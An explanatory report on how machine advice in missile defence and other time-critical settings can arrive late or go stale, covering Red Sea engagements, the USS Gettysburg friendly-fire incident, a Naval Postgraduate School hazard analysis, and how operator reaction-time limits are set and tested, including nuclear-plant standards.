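# Late and Outdated Machine Advice in Time-Critical Decisions: Response-Time Limits, Alerts, Training and Concepts of Operations

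## How machine advice can come too late or go out of date

A decision aid is software that turns data into a recommended action, which a human operator may accept, reject or change. Armed forces have used such aids for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish older aids, which follow fixed rules and always give the same answer to the same input, from newer ones that learn patterns from large volumes of data. Air-defence crews, targeting staffs, pilots and control-room operators use one kind or the other, and much of the advice they get is useful only for a limited time. A recommendation to fire at an incoming missile is useless once the missile has struck, and may become useless sooner if the situation changes while the recommendation is still on the screen.

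### A missile over the Red Sea

In early 2024, US destroyers in the Red Sea were shooting down anti-ship ballistic missiles fired by the Houthis, a militia in Yemen. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told CBS that his crew could see such a missile one to two minutes before it arrived, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 50 miles a minute. At that speed, the crew first sees the missile when it is 50 to 100 miles away, and it comes more than 12 miles closer during a 15-second decision.

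In that time, radar must detect the object, and the ship's combat system must turn the detections into a track, an estimate of the object's position and heading. A person or machine must then identify the track as friend, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply. The system can then advise the crew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a setting on Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, that picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew to engage them by hand.

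The crew then decides whether to fire. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney told reporters that the crew checks whether the missile is inbound, whether the ship's weapons can reach it, and whether the launch might hurt anyone out on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He said the whole process takes "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." The interceptor launches only after that, and it still has to fly to its target.

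Suppose, for illustration, that the missile is 90 seconds away and the interceptor needs 50 seconds to launch and meet it at a safe distance. The deadline, meaning the last moment at which a decision can still affect the outcome, is then 40 seconds away. If the combat system takes 5 seconds from receiving the radar data to displaying a recommendation, that delay is its machine latency, and the crew has 35 seconds left to decide. The recommendation is a course of action, meaning one complete option for responding, such as firing a particular interceptor at a particular time.

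Data age is the time since the newest observation used in a recommendation. It keeps growing while people think. If the captain takes 15 seconds to consider the recommendation and no fresh radar data come in, he acts on data at least 20 seconds old, and the missile has moved nearly 17 miles. Normally the radar refreshes the track and the problem stays small. It becomes serious when a sensor or a data link fails but the screen looks the same.

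The concept of operations, or CONOPS, is the document that sets out how a force or crew will use a system, who decides what, and in what sequence. Without one, a crew would spend part of its 35 seconds working out who may give the order.

### Approving an action and stopping one

Aegis has another setting, in which the system fires without human action at any threat that meets preset conditions, and a person can only halt the engagement. The Army's Patriot missile system offers the same choice between a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines the official US terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may have found them, ranked them and timed the shot. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, and the operator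 can step in and end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." The operator's veto therefore works only if it comes before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. A system that needs approval holds its fire, while a system that the operator can only veto launches an interceptor. Holding fire may lose the ship if the missile is real, and launching kills the passengers if the target is a misidentified airliner. No setting protects against a slow operator in both cases, so a commander who chooses a mode also chooses which mistake to risk. Very fast threats favour automatic fire. Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues cite, made automatic engagement Patriot's default and described the time for decisions about ballistic missiles as "very limited." *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and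 Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) includes a fictional scene in which the machine fires while a young officer is still on the telephone to his captain.

In practice the line between approving and vetoing can blur. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing on a wrongly identified track. The researchers whom Kahn and colleagues quote attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One of these researchers concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system." The operators could refuse, but they had trained by rote drill on a system with a reputation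 for success. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's weapons directive does not cover software that only ranks targets or courses of action for a commander. They object that such software narrows the choice before anyone approves anything. An update of the directive was still pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

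### Four failures

Advice that was meant to arrive in time and be current can fail in four ways:

- The operator decides late. A watch officer learns that a ship is firing on friendly aircraft and gives no order to stop for almost five minutes.
- The machine advises late. Software takes 45 seconds to choose an interceptor when the deadline was 40 seconds away.
- Events overtake the advice on the screen. A strike option stays on display after the vehicle it was meant for has driven off.
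- The procedure or model behind the advice is outdated. An aid built around aircraft and cruise missiles meets its first ballistic missile.

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg was too quick to fire two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports investigators' findings that both launches fell within about a minute, that a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us," and that the battle watch captain then gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then no order could have affected either missile.

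The ship's air picture was also out of date. Watchstanders reported several recurring IFF faults, including "stale IFF video," according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for days. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was failing, so they had no reason to doubt what they saw. The air-defence brief for that night lacked full approval and had not reached every unit, and observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

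How much of this to blame on equipment is debatable. The investigators held the ship's commanding officer responsible and judged the decision to fire wrong on the information available. The Navy's short public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but leaves out the IFF and the data link. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue," and the Navy has spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Better training might have led the crew to question the screen, but it would not have corrected the wrong information on it.

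Late machine advice is harder to document because a crew that gets a late warning often cannot tell whether the software was slow or the sensor detected the object late. In January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, which shot it down with its last-resort gun. It remained unclear why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, retired Navy captain Jan van Tol suggested that it may have flown low over the water, where a ship may not detect a missile until it is well inside interceptor range. If so, even the fastest software would have made little difference.

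Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example of targeting advice that events overtake. An aid offers an analyst several ways to strike a chosen target. New intelligence then shows that the target is preparing to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft and weapons already in the area. The revised course of action uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of harm to civilians. The new advice is therefore worse than the old in one respect, and a commander now has to weigh the risk of escape against that harm. The update happens because the analyst asks for it, so if the analyst had missed the new intelligence, the first set of options would have remained unchanged. Old records can do similar damage over a much longer period. In press accounts, US officials have blamed outdated intelligence for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab,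 Iran.

Models go out of date less visibly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The Red Sea was one such setting. According to Cooper, nobody had fired an anti-ship ballistic missile at shipping before the Houthis did, so an aid trained only on records of earlier combat would have had no example of one. Documents also go out of date, and a crew may follow one CONOPS while the aid's advice assumes another. Cruz and colleagues examine this hazard for missile defence.

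### Where such aids are in use

Recent reporting, mostly about the US armed forces, shows demand for speed. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior officers also saw a key role for AI in the command-and-control system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. For targeting, the US military uses the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data, detects and tracks objects, and supports decisions. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reported that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" in the 2026 war with Iran. His claim deserves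 some caution because he was judging his own service's equipment.

Civilian operators face a milder form of the same difficulty. Control-room staff at power plants and on electricity grids must act on alarms before a fault spreads. Kahn and colleagues observe that automation has made flying airliners much safer but has also given pilots fewer occasions to take over in complicated situations, which may weaken their skill at doing so.

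### Checking takes time

More checking catches bad advice but delays decisions, and faster approval lets more bad advice through. In the invented example above, a crew that spends 20 of its 35 seconds asking another ship to confirm the track has 15 left, and the advice is 20 seconds older. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, shows how a service may settle this with a written rule. When a contact gives no IFF reply, the crew should get as many air units as possible onto it, but if time is short, the crew must assume it is an enemy. The rule is reasonable for a ship under attack but dangerous when the IFF has failed and nobody on watch knows.

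Faster approval can also be dangerous. Patriot crews before 2003 had learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) recalls an older example from medicine, a radiation-treatment machine that halted so often, with such poorly explained error messages, that its operators pressed "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction came, they confirmed the treatment by pressing "P" again, and in one case an operator unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

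Adding people to the decision does not reliably solve the problem. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track and trains them to doubt their equipment. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress and already fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft descending.

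A faster machine or an earlier warning should ease the conflict if operators can spend the time saved on checking, but they may not get that time. Critics warned at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), Dennis Phua argues that during international crises software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but working out what an adversary intends remains slow, and leaders who feel pressed to respond may act on the warning before they understand it. Phua suggests asking first whether a response is reversible. The same test makes sense aboard a destroyer, where a crew can clear the deck on a doubtful warning, lose little if it proves false, and use the remaining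 seconds to check it before a launch.

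## A hazard analysis of late advice in missile defence

Cruz and colleagues (2021) analysed, failure by failure, how a decision aid in missile defence might advise too late. Their report is also the source of the fictional officer who was still on the telephone when his ship fired. They were five systems-engineering students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, including two employees of the Missile Defense Agency and a Marine Corps pilot, and the report was their capstone, the joint project that completes the degree. Their advisor, Bonnie Johnson, teaches systems engineering there. The capstone was part of a wider Navy study, from which Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* that such aids bring new dangers whose causes may be hard to detect, predict or prevent.

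The students in the capstone analysed a hypothetical aid. They wrote that air and missile defence did not use machine learning at the time, and they asked what could go wrong if a learning system began recommending courses of action. They mostly assumed a semi-automatic arrangement.

### From an engagement to a list of failures

The students first divided a generic engagement into four functions: sensing the threat, communicating, engaging the threat, and checking whether the interceptor hit. Most of the timing concerns arise in communicating, when the crew and the aid settle on a course of action. The recommendation may come late, the CONOPS may be out of date, or the crew may choose a course of action that no longer fits the situation. After the first shot, if the check takes too long or the report of a miss arrives late, a second interceptor may have no chance of reaching the target.

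The students then drew a failure tree for each of three scenarios. A failure tree works back from an accident, such as a warhead landing on a city, to the hazards that would allow it and the failures behind each hazard. The tree for the first scenario ends in fifteen failures, which the students divided between the crew and the aid. They used the trees only to find and sort failures, although engineers often also assign a probability to each branch and combine these into a probability for the accident.

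In the last step, the students gave each failure one of five likelihoods, from low to high, and one of five impacts, from negligible to critical. A grid converted each pair into an overall rating of Low, Moderate or High, and the students averaged these ratings to rate the scenario. They took this procedure from the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which US agencies use for the security and privacy of information systems. The grid does not measure time. When the impact is serious, a low likelihood gives a rating of Low, medium gives Moderate and medium-high gives High.

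### When the crew and the aid disagree

In scenario 1, an intercontinental ballistic missile suspected of carrying a nuclear warhead is heading for the continental United States. Sensors detect and track it. Commanders work out a course of action from their standing procedures, while the aid works out its own from the incoming data. If the two differ, the crew must pick one, and the longer they take, the less time they have to intercept the missile.

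The students identified four hazards: the response comes too late, the countermeasure is wrong, the defenders target the wrong object, and the interception happens at the wrong place or time. Six of the fifteen failures concern time. One of them, the failure to update a recommendation, appears under two hazards.

| Failure | Likelihood, impact | Rating | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew fails to make a time-sensitive decision | High, critical | High | Training and standards; current CONOPS; required reaction time |
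| Crew fails to follow timely protocols with the aid | Medium-low, moderate | Low | Training and standards; current CONOPS; required reaction time |
| Aid fails to provide a timely recommendation | Low, moderate | Low | Response-time standards |
| Aid fails to update a time-sensitive recommendation (hazard: late response) | Low, serious | Low | Response-time standards; regular updates and alerts |
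| Crew delays its decision after conflicting recommendations | Medium-high, serious | High | Response-time standards; training |
| Aid fails to update a time-sensitive recommendation (hazard: wrong place or time of interception) | Medium, critical | High | Programming; analysis of the user's input |

Both High ratings for the crew are due to the disagreement, because the students reasoned that leaders whose answer differs from the aid's will probably not decide in time. Their main remedy was therefore to prevent disagreement by programming the aid to follow the same CONOPS as the crew and updating both together. For several failures, they also wanted the aid to take in the crew's recommendation before computing its best answer.

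That should save time, but it makes the aid less useful as a check. If the crew and the aid both follow the same wrong document, they will quickly agree on the wrong action. A disagreement is sometimes the only sign that one of them has made a mistake. The students did not discuss this drawback.

### Recomputing when the operator does not answer

The most specific remedy in the capstone is a timeout. The operator has a set time to respond to the aid's recommendation. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the aid recomputes from the latest data and notifies the operator of the new best option. The rule addresses both slow operators and old advice, and it keeps the decision with a person. In the students' opening story, by contrast, the machine fires automatically once the missile crosses a preset threshold.

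They proposed no figure for the limit, although its usefulness depends on how long it is. In the invented engagement from the previous section, the deadline is 40 seconds away and the machine latency is 5 seconds. If the operator has 15 seconds to answer, the new recommendation appears 25 seconds into the engagement and leaves 15 seconds to act. If the operator has 30 seconds, it appears exactly at the deadline. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, so a sensible limit for scenario 1 would be much longer than one for a ship under attack.

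The rule is also incomplete. One entry in the capstone has the aid wait for the limit to pass before it updates, while another calls for continual updates. If the aid recomputes only after a timeout, an operator who answers just inside the limit approves advice based on the oldest data the rule allows, and no warning appears. If it recomputes continually, the limit only determines when the operator learns of a change.

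The students also did not say what should happen if the operator ignores the second recommendation too. The aid could keep recomputing until the missile lands. For such cases, Johnson, Miller and colleagues suggest that people should weigh the options when there is time, and that engagement decisions may have to become more automatic when there is very little. That would bring back the choice the timeout avoids, between holding fire and firing without approval.

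The capstone's summary calls for time standards that the aid must meet, but the detailed entry for a late recommendation prescribes the same timeout on the operator's answer. That timeout starts when the advice appears on the screen, so it cannot help a crew that is still waiting for the advice.

### What to build and what to maintain

The students assigned every remedy to a phase of the system's life. Most of the work on timing happens during design. In the first phase, concept refinement, the developers set the time limits, write the CONOPS and decide what training operators will need. They build the timeout in the next phase, technology development, and later program the aid to follow the CONOPS. Once the system is in service, the remaining jobs are to train the crew, retrain them every year, distribute the current CONOPS, and keep the aid's data and alerts up to date.

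A unit that receives an aid without a timeout cannot add one through training, and the students warned that risks discovered after deployment would probably take substantial work to fix. But a unit can undo a good design by neglecting upkeep. If it receives a new CONOPS and nobody reprograms the aid, the aid's advice will start to conflict with the CONOPS, and the students considered such conflict the main cause of late decisions.

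### Drones and a disputed airfield

Slow advice gets a worse rating in scenario 2. A destroyer has met several swarms of harmless surveillance drones, and its aid has learned from them. A smaller, armed swarm then approaches, and the aid does not recognise it as a threat. The students rated the aid's failure to respond in time High, with medium-high likelihood and serious impact, because the aid lacked the information to reach a timely decision. They proposed response-time standards, with a limit that changes as the threat comes closer. A changing limit is more useful than the fixed one implied in scenario 1, since a swarm at two miles leaves less time than one at ten. It would not have saved this ship, though, because the aid did not recognise the threat and so would not have started timing its response.

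In Scenario 3, two aids give conflicting advice on defending an airfield. The strategic aid, which has the wider picture, recommends engaging enemy bombers, while the local aid gives priority to the cruise missiles the bombers have launched. The students rated a late update from the strategic aid Moderate. They wanted that aid to handle several recommendations at once and still meet its time standard. They gave the same rating to local commanders failing to tell the strategic aid what they had done, and proposed real-time communication to prevent this. Without such communication, the strategic aid would keep advising on a situation that the local crew had already changed.

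### How far the ratings hold

Cruz and colleagues admitted that the risks were "unquantifiable" because the systems were hypothetical. They based the ratings on their tactical knowledge and their experience with risk assessments, and they recommended a quantitative analysis once real aids existed. Expert judgement is a reasonable start when there are no data, but theirs is not consistent even within the capstone.

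The clearest example is the failure to update a recommendation, which has two entries. They differ in impact, which is defensible because old advice may harm an interceptor's aim more than the speed of a response. But the likelihood also rises from low to medium, even though the same aid fails in the same way in the same scenario. The remedies differ too. The Low entry lists response-time standards and alerts, while the High entry lists only "programming" and analysis of user input.

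The late recommendation's appearance in the summary of High risks is probably a clerical error. The detailed analysis rates it Low and names it as one of the two lowest risks in scenario 1, and the summary of Low risks also lists it. A misfire calculation is High in the text of the analysis but Moderate in the tables. The concluding chapter first gives the clash between aids in scenario 3 a low probability and then a medium-high one.

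A more serious problem is that several low ratings assume the hazard has already been fixed. The students considered a failure to update unlikely because the aid "should be programmed to continually update." They considered a late recommendation unlikely because the aid would still decide in time, which assumes that the failure under study does not occur. In scenario 3, they reasoned that time standards would be in place. These ratings are estimates of the risk that remains after a successful fix, but the same tables also include estimates of the risk before any fix. The students nevertheless described their analysis as covering worst cases.

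In scenario 1, the students judged the crew's late decision on the assumption that a disagreement had already occurred, but judged the aid's late advice assuming that its software worked. This difference biases the comparison against people and partly explains why the crew appears to be the greater risk. Crews may well be slower than software, but these ratings cannot establish that.

The students seem to underrate the impact of user error. In their list of hazards common to all computer systems, they gave it a high likelihood but only a minor impact, "because the AI will be making the recommendations." But the user makes the decision in a semi-automatic system, and in scenario 1 the students rated the impact of a late decision as critical. The Patriot operators of 2003 were also acting on a machine's recommendation.

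The students also discussed excessive trust, citing the Vincennes as a case of overconfidence in the system. They wrote that Aegis had categorised the airliner as an enemy fighter, but Kahn and colleagues attribute the error to the crew. Whichever account is right, a timeout does not protect against an operator who trusts the aid too much, because such an operator answers well within the limit.

Ratings of this kind can affect how closely people examine the software. Miller and Nagy write in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety* that critical risks call for more rigorous scrutiny, including code review, which is impractical for functions that use machine learning. They propose giving those functions less autonomy. If a risk is mistakenly rated Low, the aid could therefore receive less scrutiny and more autonomy than it should.

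Averaging the ratings for a scenario also hides risk. The detailed analysis of scenario 1 contains six High ratings, five Moderate and four Low, and the overall result is Moderate. In an engagement, one missed deadline can be enough to lose the city, however well the backup policy works, so a good result at one step may not make up for a bad one at another.

### What a measured version would need

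A decision is late when the aid's latency plus the crew's reaction time exceeds the time between the arrival of the data and the deadline. The likelihood of a late decision is the share of engagements in which this happens. Testers would need the full range of all three times to estimate it, because the slowest cases cause late decisions and an average would hide them. They would also need separate reaction times for crews that agree with the aid and crews that do not, since disagreement causes the delay in scenario 1. To test the timeout, they would run the same engagements with and without it, and record whether the new advice came before the deadline and whether the crew used it. They would then rate each failure before and after the remedy.

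A crew could meet the deadline in all of 35 trials and still have a true late-decision rate of about 8 percent. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that no practical dataset covers every possible event, so even a large set of trials may leave out the situation that causes the failure. Peh (2021), in *Strategy to Improve the Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis from the same Navy study, argues that trust depends on the external environment and other systems as well as on the operator and the aid. Reaction times measured in a quiet simulator may therefore be shorter than those in real operations.

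Before Cruz and colleagues wrote, another capstone that Johnson advised had already done some of the timing work. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) estimated how long defenders have between detecting a threat and being hit by dividing the distance at which a radar detects the threat by the threat's speed. A Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile covers about 206 kilometres a minute by the paper's figures, and a ship's Aegis radar detects it at 310 kilometres, which leaves 1.5 minutes. A slower drone, detected much farther away by an early-warning radar, leaves 58.7 minutes.

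Their middle case, the DF-21D missile, leaves 9.72 minutes, but that figure does not match their inputs. It corresponds to a flight of 2,000 kilometres, while their list of threats gives a range of 12,000 kilometres for the missile and 4,828 for the radar, which would leave more than 23 minutes. The interceptor's flight must also fit within each of the three times, so the crew has less than 1.5 minutes to decide about the DF-17.

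Jones and colleagues then simulated engagements. They gave each step a range of possible durations and counted an engagement as a success if the defenders finished every step before the threat arrived. In their main runs, people decided alone in the 58.7-minute case, had an aid in the 9.72-minute case, and left the decision to full automation in the 1.5-minute case. These runs do not cover an operator with an aid in the 1.5-minute case. The team left the timing of human decisions to future work, and Cruz and colleagues, who cited this capstone, did not address it.

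Johnson's later work addresses other questions. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, presented another student's simulations of a ship using a laser against drone swarms. The ship won 66 percent of engagements when it shot at the closest drone first and 89 percent when it shot at the armed drone first. Three learning methods correctly predicted the winner in 77 to 97 percent of runs, in tests of 34 or 35 runs each. The 2021 capstone lacked measurements of this kind, but they concern the accuracy of advice, not its timing.

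In the same talk, Johnson proposed that an aid should detect when its output is uncertain, alert the operator and revert to manual control. That would be a sensible safeguard early in an engagement, but near the deadline it would leave the operator almost no time to make a hard decision. Such an aid would therefore need to track the time remaining.

Johnson, Green and colleagues came closest to this in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (March 2023). They divided an engagement into 28 functions, including "Determine Time Available", and scored eight AI methods for each. They recommended linear regression, a simple way of predicting a quantity from other measurements, for determining the time available. The scores were subjective, and the team did not build the function or measure any response times.

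## How a required reaction time is set

Cruz and colleagues proposed a limit on how long an operator may take to answer but did not specify a number. Designers can calculate it by subtracting the time the sensors, the software and the weapon need from the time available before the deadline. The remainder is the required reaction time, the longest an operator may take from seeing a recommendation to deciding on it. Finding out whether crews can decide that fast requires timing them.

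### Working back from the deadline

A time budget divides the time before the deadline among sensors, machine, operator and action. The operator's part comes from a subtraction:

*operator time ≤ time available − sensing − machine latency − execution*

Here, the time available runs from the threat's first appearance to the last moment the defenders can safely stop it. Execution covers everything after the decision, including the interceptor's flight.

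In an invented case, a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 27.6 kilometres away. With heights in metres, the factor 4.12 allows for the Earth's curvature and the slight bending of radar waves in the air.

The crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 75 seconds to get from the horizon to that point. The interceptor averages 600 metres a second, so it needs about 8 seconds to fly 5 kilometres. Sensing, computing and launching take another 20 seconds, which leaves the operator about 47 seconds to react. A missile flying at 800 metres a second covers the same distance in 28 seconds, which leaves the operator no time to react, and training can't change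 that.

Designers can give the operator more time in several ways, and the gain from some of them depends on the missile's speed. Making the equipment 10 seconds faster gives the operator 10 more seconds against either missile. Raising the radar from 20 to 30 metres adds about 4 kilometres of warning, or 14 seconds against the slower missile but only 5 against the faster one.

Allowing time for a second shot cuts the operator's time in this example from 47 seconds to 27. Suppose the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, and then immediately launches another to meet the missile 5 kilometres from the ship. The first interception must then happen 9 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point 13 seconds before it would reach the 5-kilometre point, and the first interceptor has to fly for 7 seconds longer.

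Jones and colleagues split each simulated engagement into 17 steps, from collecting sensor data to authorising another attack, and divided the available time equally among them. Each step got 3.45 minutes in the 58.7-minute case and a little over 5 seconds in the 1.5-minute case. In the shorter case, full automation stopped the threat in 835 of 1,000 runs. The team assumed that every interceptor hits, so the other 165 runs failed only because time ran out.

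In the 9.72-minute case, the team first decided how far to automate each step by judging how much harm a machine's mistake would do there. With those settings, the defenders lost all 1,000 runs. The team then increased the automation of six steps, and the defenders won all 1,000. The six included every step that the team had rated a moderate or high risk, such as checking for friendly forces nearby and choosing how to attack, so it met the deadline by going against its own risk assessment. These results don't show how fast people can work, because the team derived the step times from the threat's flight time.

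Subtraction also assumes that the operator's time does not depend on the machine's, which may be wrong. Allgood, Schryver and colleagues, in *Application of Human Decision Field Theory to Estimation of Air-to-Ground Combat Identification*, modelled an Army commander who must decide whether a vehicle seen by a small drone is an enemy. The simulated commander repeatedly weighs the possible gains and losses until a preference is strong enough to act on. If it stays weak, the commander asks for more data, and both the request and the reply must cross the network. Older data weaken the preference, so a slow network both delays the message and makes the commander hesitate for longer once it arrives.

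The mean time to identify the vehicle was 47 seconds with one network link, 76 seconds with 10 and 193 seconds with 15. In another set of runs, it ranged from 75 seconds when enemies were likely and trust in the system was high to 290 seconds in a friendly area with low trust. The sizes of these increases deserve little weight. An average of 2.14 rounds of deciding took 148 seconds in one condition, while 2.27 rounds took 219 seconds in another, which is hard to explain unless the program counted only whole rounds. The default settings also came from a survey of just three military experts. But the direction of the effect is plausible, so a designer who adds 10 seconds of delay may have to allow more than 10 extra seconds.

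### Why an average is not enough

Suppose that officers in a simulator take a median of 20 seconds to answer a recommendation. A 30-second limit would still be tight, because response times usually have a long tail. An officer needs at least a second or two to answer, and a confused one can take a minute.

A common way to describe such times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The chance of missing a limit is then

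*P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ)*

where T is the limit, m is the median, σ measures the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Analysts of nuclear plants use a formula of this kind, the HCR/ORE correlation, which is among the methods in the human-reliability calculator that Kohlhepp (2005) examined.

With a median of 20 seconds and a σ of 0.5, the mean is about 23 seconds. Officers would still miss a 30-second limit about 21 percent of the time and a 47-second limit about 4 percent. Applied to the ship above, the same officers do much worse as the missile gets faster:

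| Missile speed (metres a second) | Time left for the operator | Share of late decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47 seconds | 4% |
| 400 | 28 seconds | 24% |
| 500 | 17 seconds | 63% |
| 800 | none | 100% |

A limit set for the slowest missile would seem safe but be too long for faster ones. The designer has to set the limit for the fastest threat the crew will handle by hand, or let it change with the threat.

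If a commander will accept at most 1 percent of decisions being late, these officers need 64 seconds. To reach 1 percent within 47 seconds, they could cut their median from 20 seconds to about 15. Alternatively, they could keep the same median and become more consistent, with a σ of about 0.37. Training that shortens the slowest responses can therefore reduce late decisions as much as training that speeds up everyone.

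The median and spread here are invented. Commander Robertson's estimate that his crew's whole process took nine to 20 seconds suggests that practised crews are faster and more consistent. But he was recalling engagements that had ended well, so his estimate may leave out the slowest decisions.

The time available also varies, because a missile may turn or the radar may pick it up late. If 47 seconds is only the median time available, with a σ of 0.3, the share of late decisions rises from 4 to about 7 percent. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that single figures for the time required and the time available can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions. They used a large set of task times in simulated nuclear accidents to build a distribution of the time required, which analysts can adjust for the circumstances.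 Analysts of nuclear accidents often use one best estimate of the time available, but Suh (2021) considers this inadequate for severe accidents, because their physical course is uncertain.

In 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, published IDHEAS-ECA, a method that takes both kinds of variation into account. Analysts estimate the probability P<sub>t</sub> that the crew runs out of time and, separately, the probability P<sub>c</sub> that it makes a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). If a crew is late 7 percent of the time and mistaken 5 percent of the time, it fails about 12 percent of the time. Time pressure is one of the factors that raise P<sub>c</sub>, so a commander who orders a crew to hurry may lower P<sub>t</sub> but raise P<sub>c</sub>.

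The method also works for very short limits. An NRC example for an emergency in a confined space compares a bell curve of the time people need with a fixed 60 seconds. Good data for such curves are still scarce. *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Yang, Boring and Park, 2025) studied how the times for basic operator tasks vary. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop at which six experts discussed how to estimate the time required and the time available. The organisers asked for good practices and cautions, not numbers.

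### How nuclear plants test their time limits

The American Nuclear Society issued its first standard on time limits for nuclear plant operators in 1984. Designers used its *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) to decide whether an operator could perform a safety action or an automatic system had to. It set the minimum time that had to pass before a designer could count on the operator to act, although a competent operator would normally act sooner. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how plants validate and track their time limits.

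NRC reviewers follow the *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, whose human-factors chapter (NRC, 2016) covers manual actions on which a plant's safety analysis relies. The plant's owner must show that the time available for an action exceeds the time required, and that operators can perform the action correctly and reliably in the time available. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would behave. To estimate the time required, analysts break the action into small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimate how long each takes. They may assume only the minimum crew, and only those alarms and controls that would still work during the accident.

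The owner must also leave a margin. One method the NRC accepts is to make the margin as long as the slowest recovery from any single plausible mistake. If the margin is under 30 minutes, the reviewers look more closely, and the owner should have people who did not make the original estimate confirm it by at least two methods.

At an existing plant, every operating crew then performs the action in real time on a simulator that matches the plant. Their mean time must not exceed the original estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. If the crews still miss these limits after a redesign, the NRC says the owner should consider automating the action. Once the crews meet the limits, the owner keeps monitoring whether operators can still perform the action and protects the relevant steps in the procedures from accidental changes.

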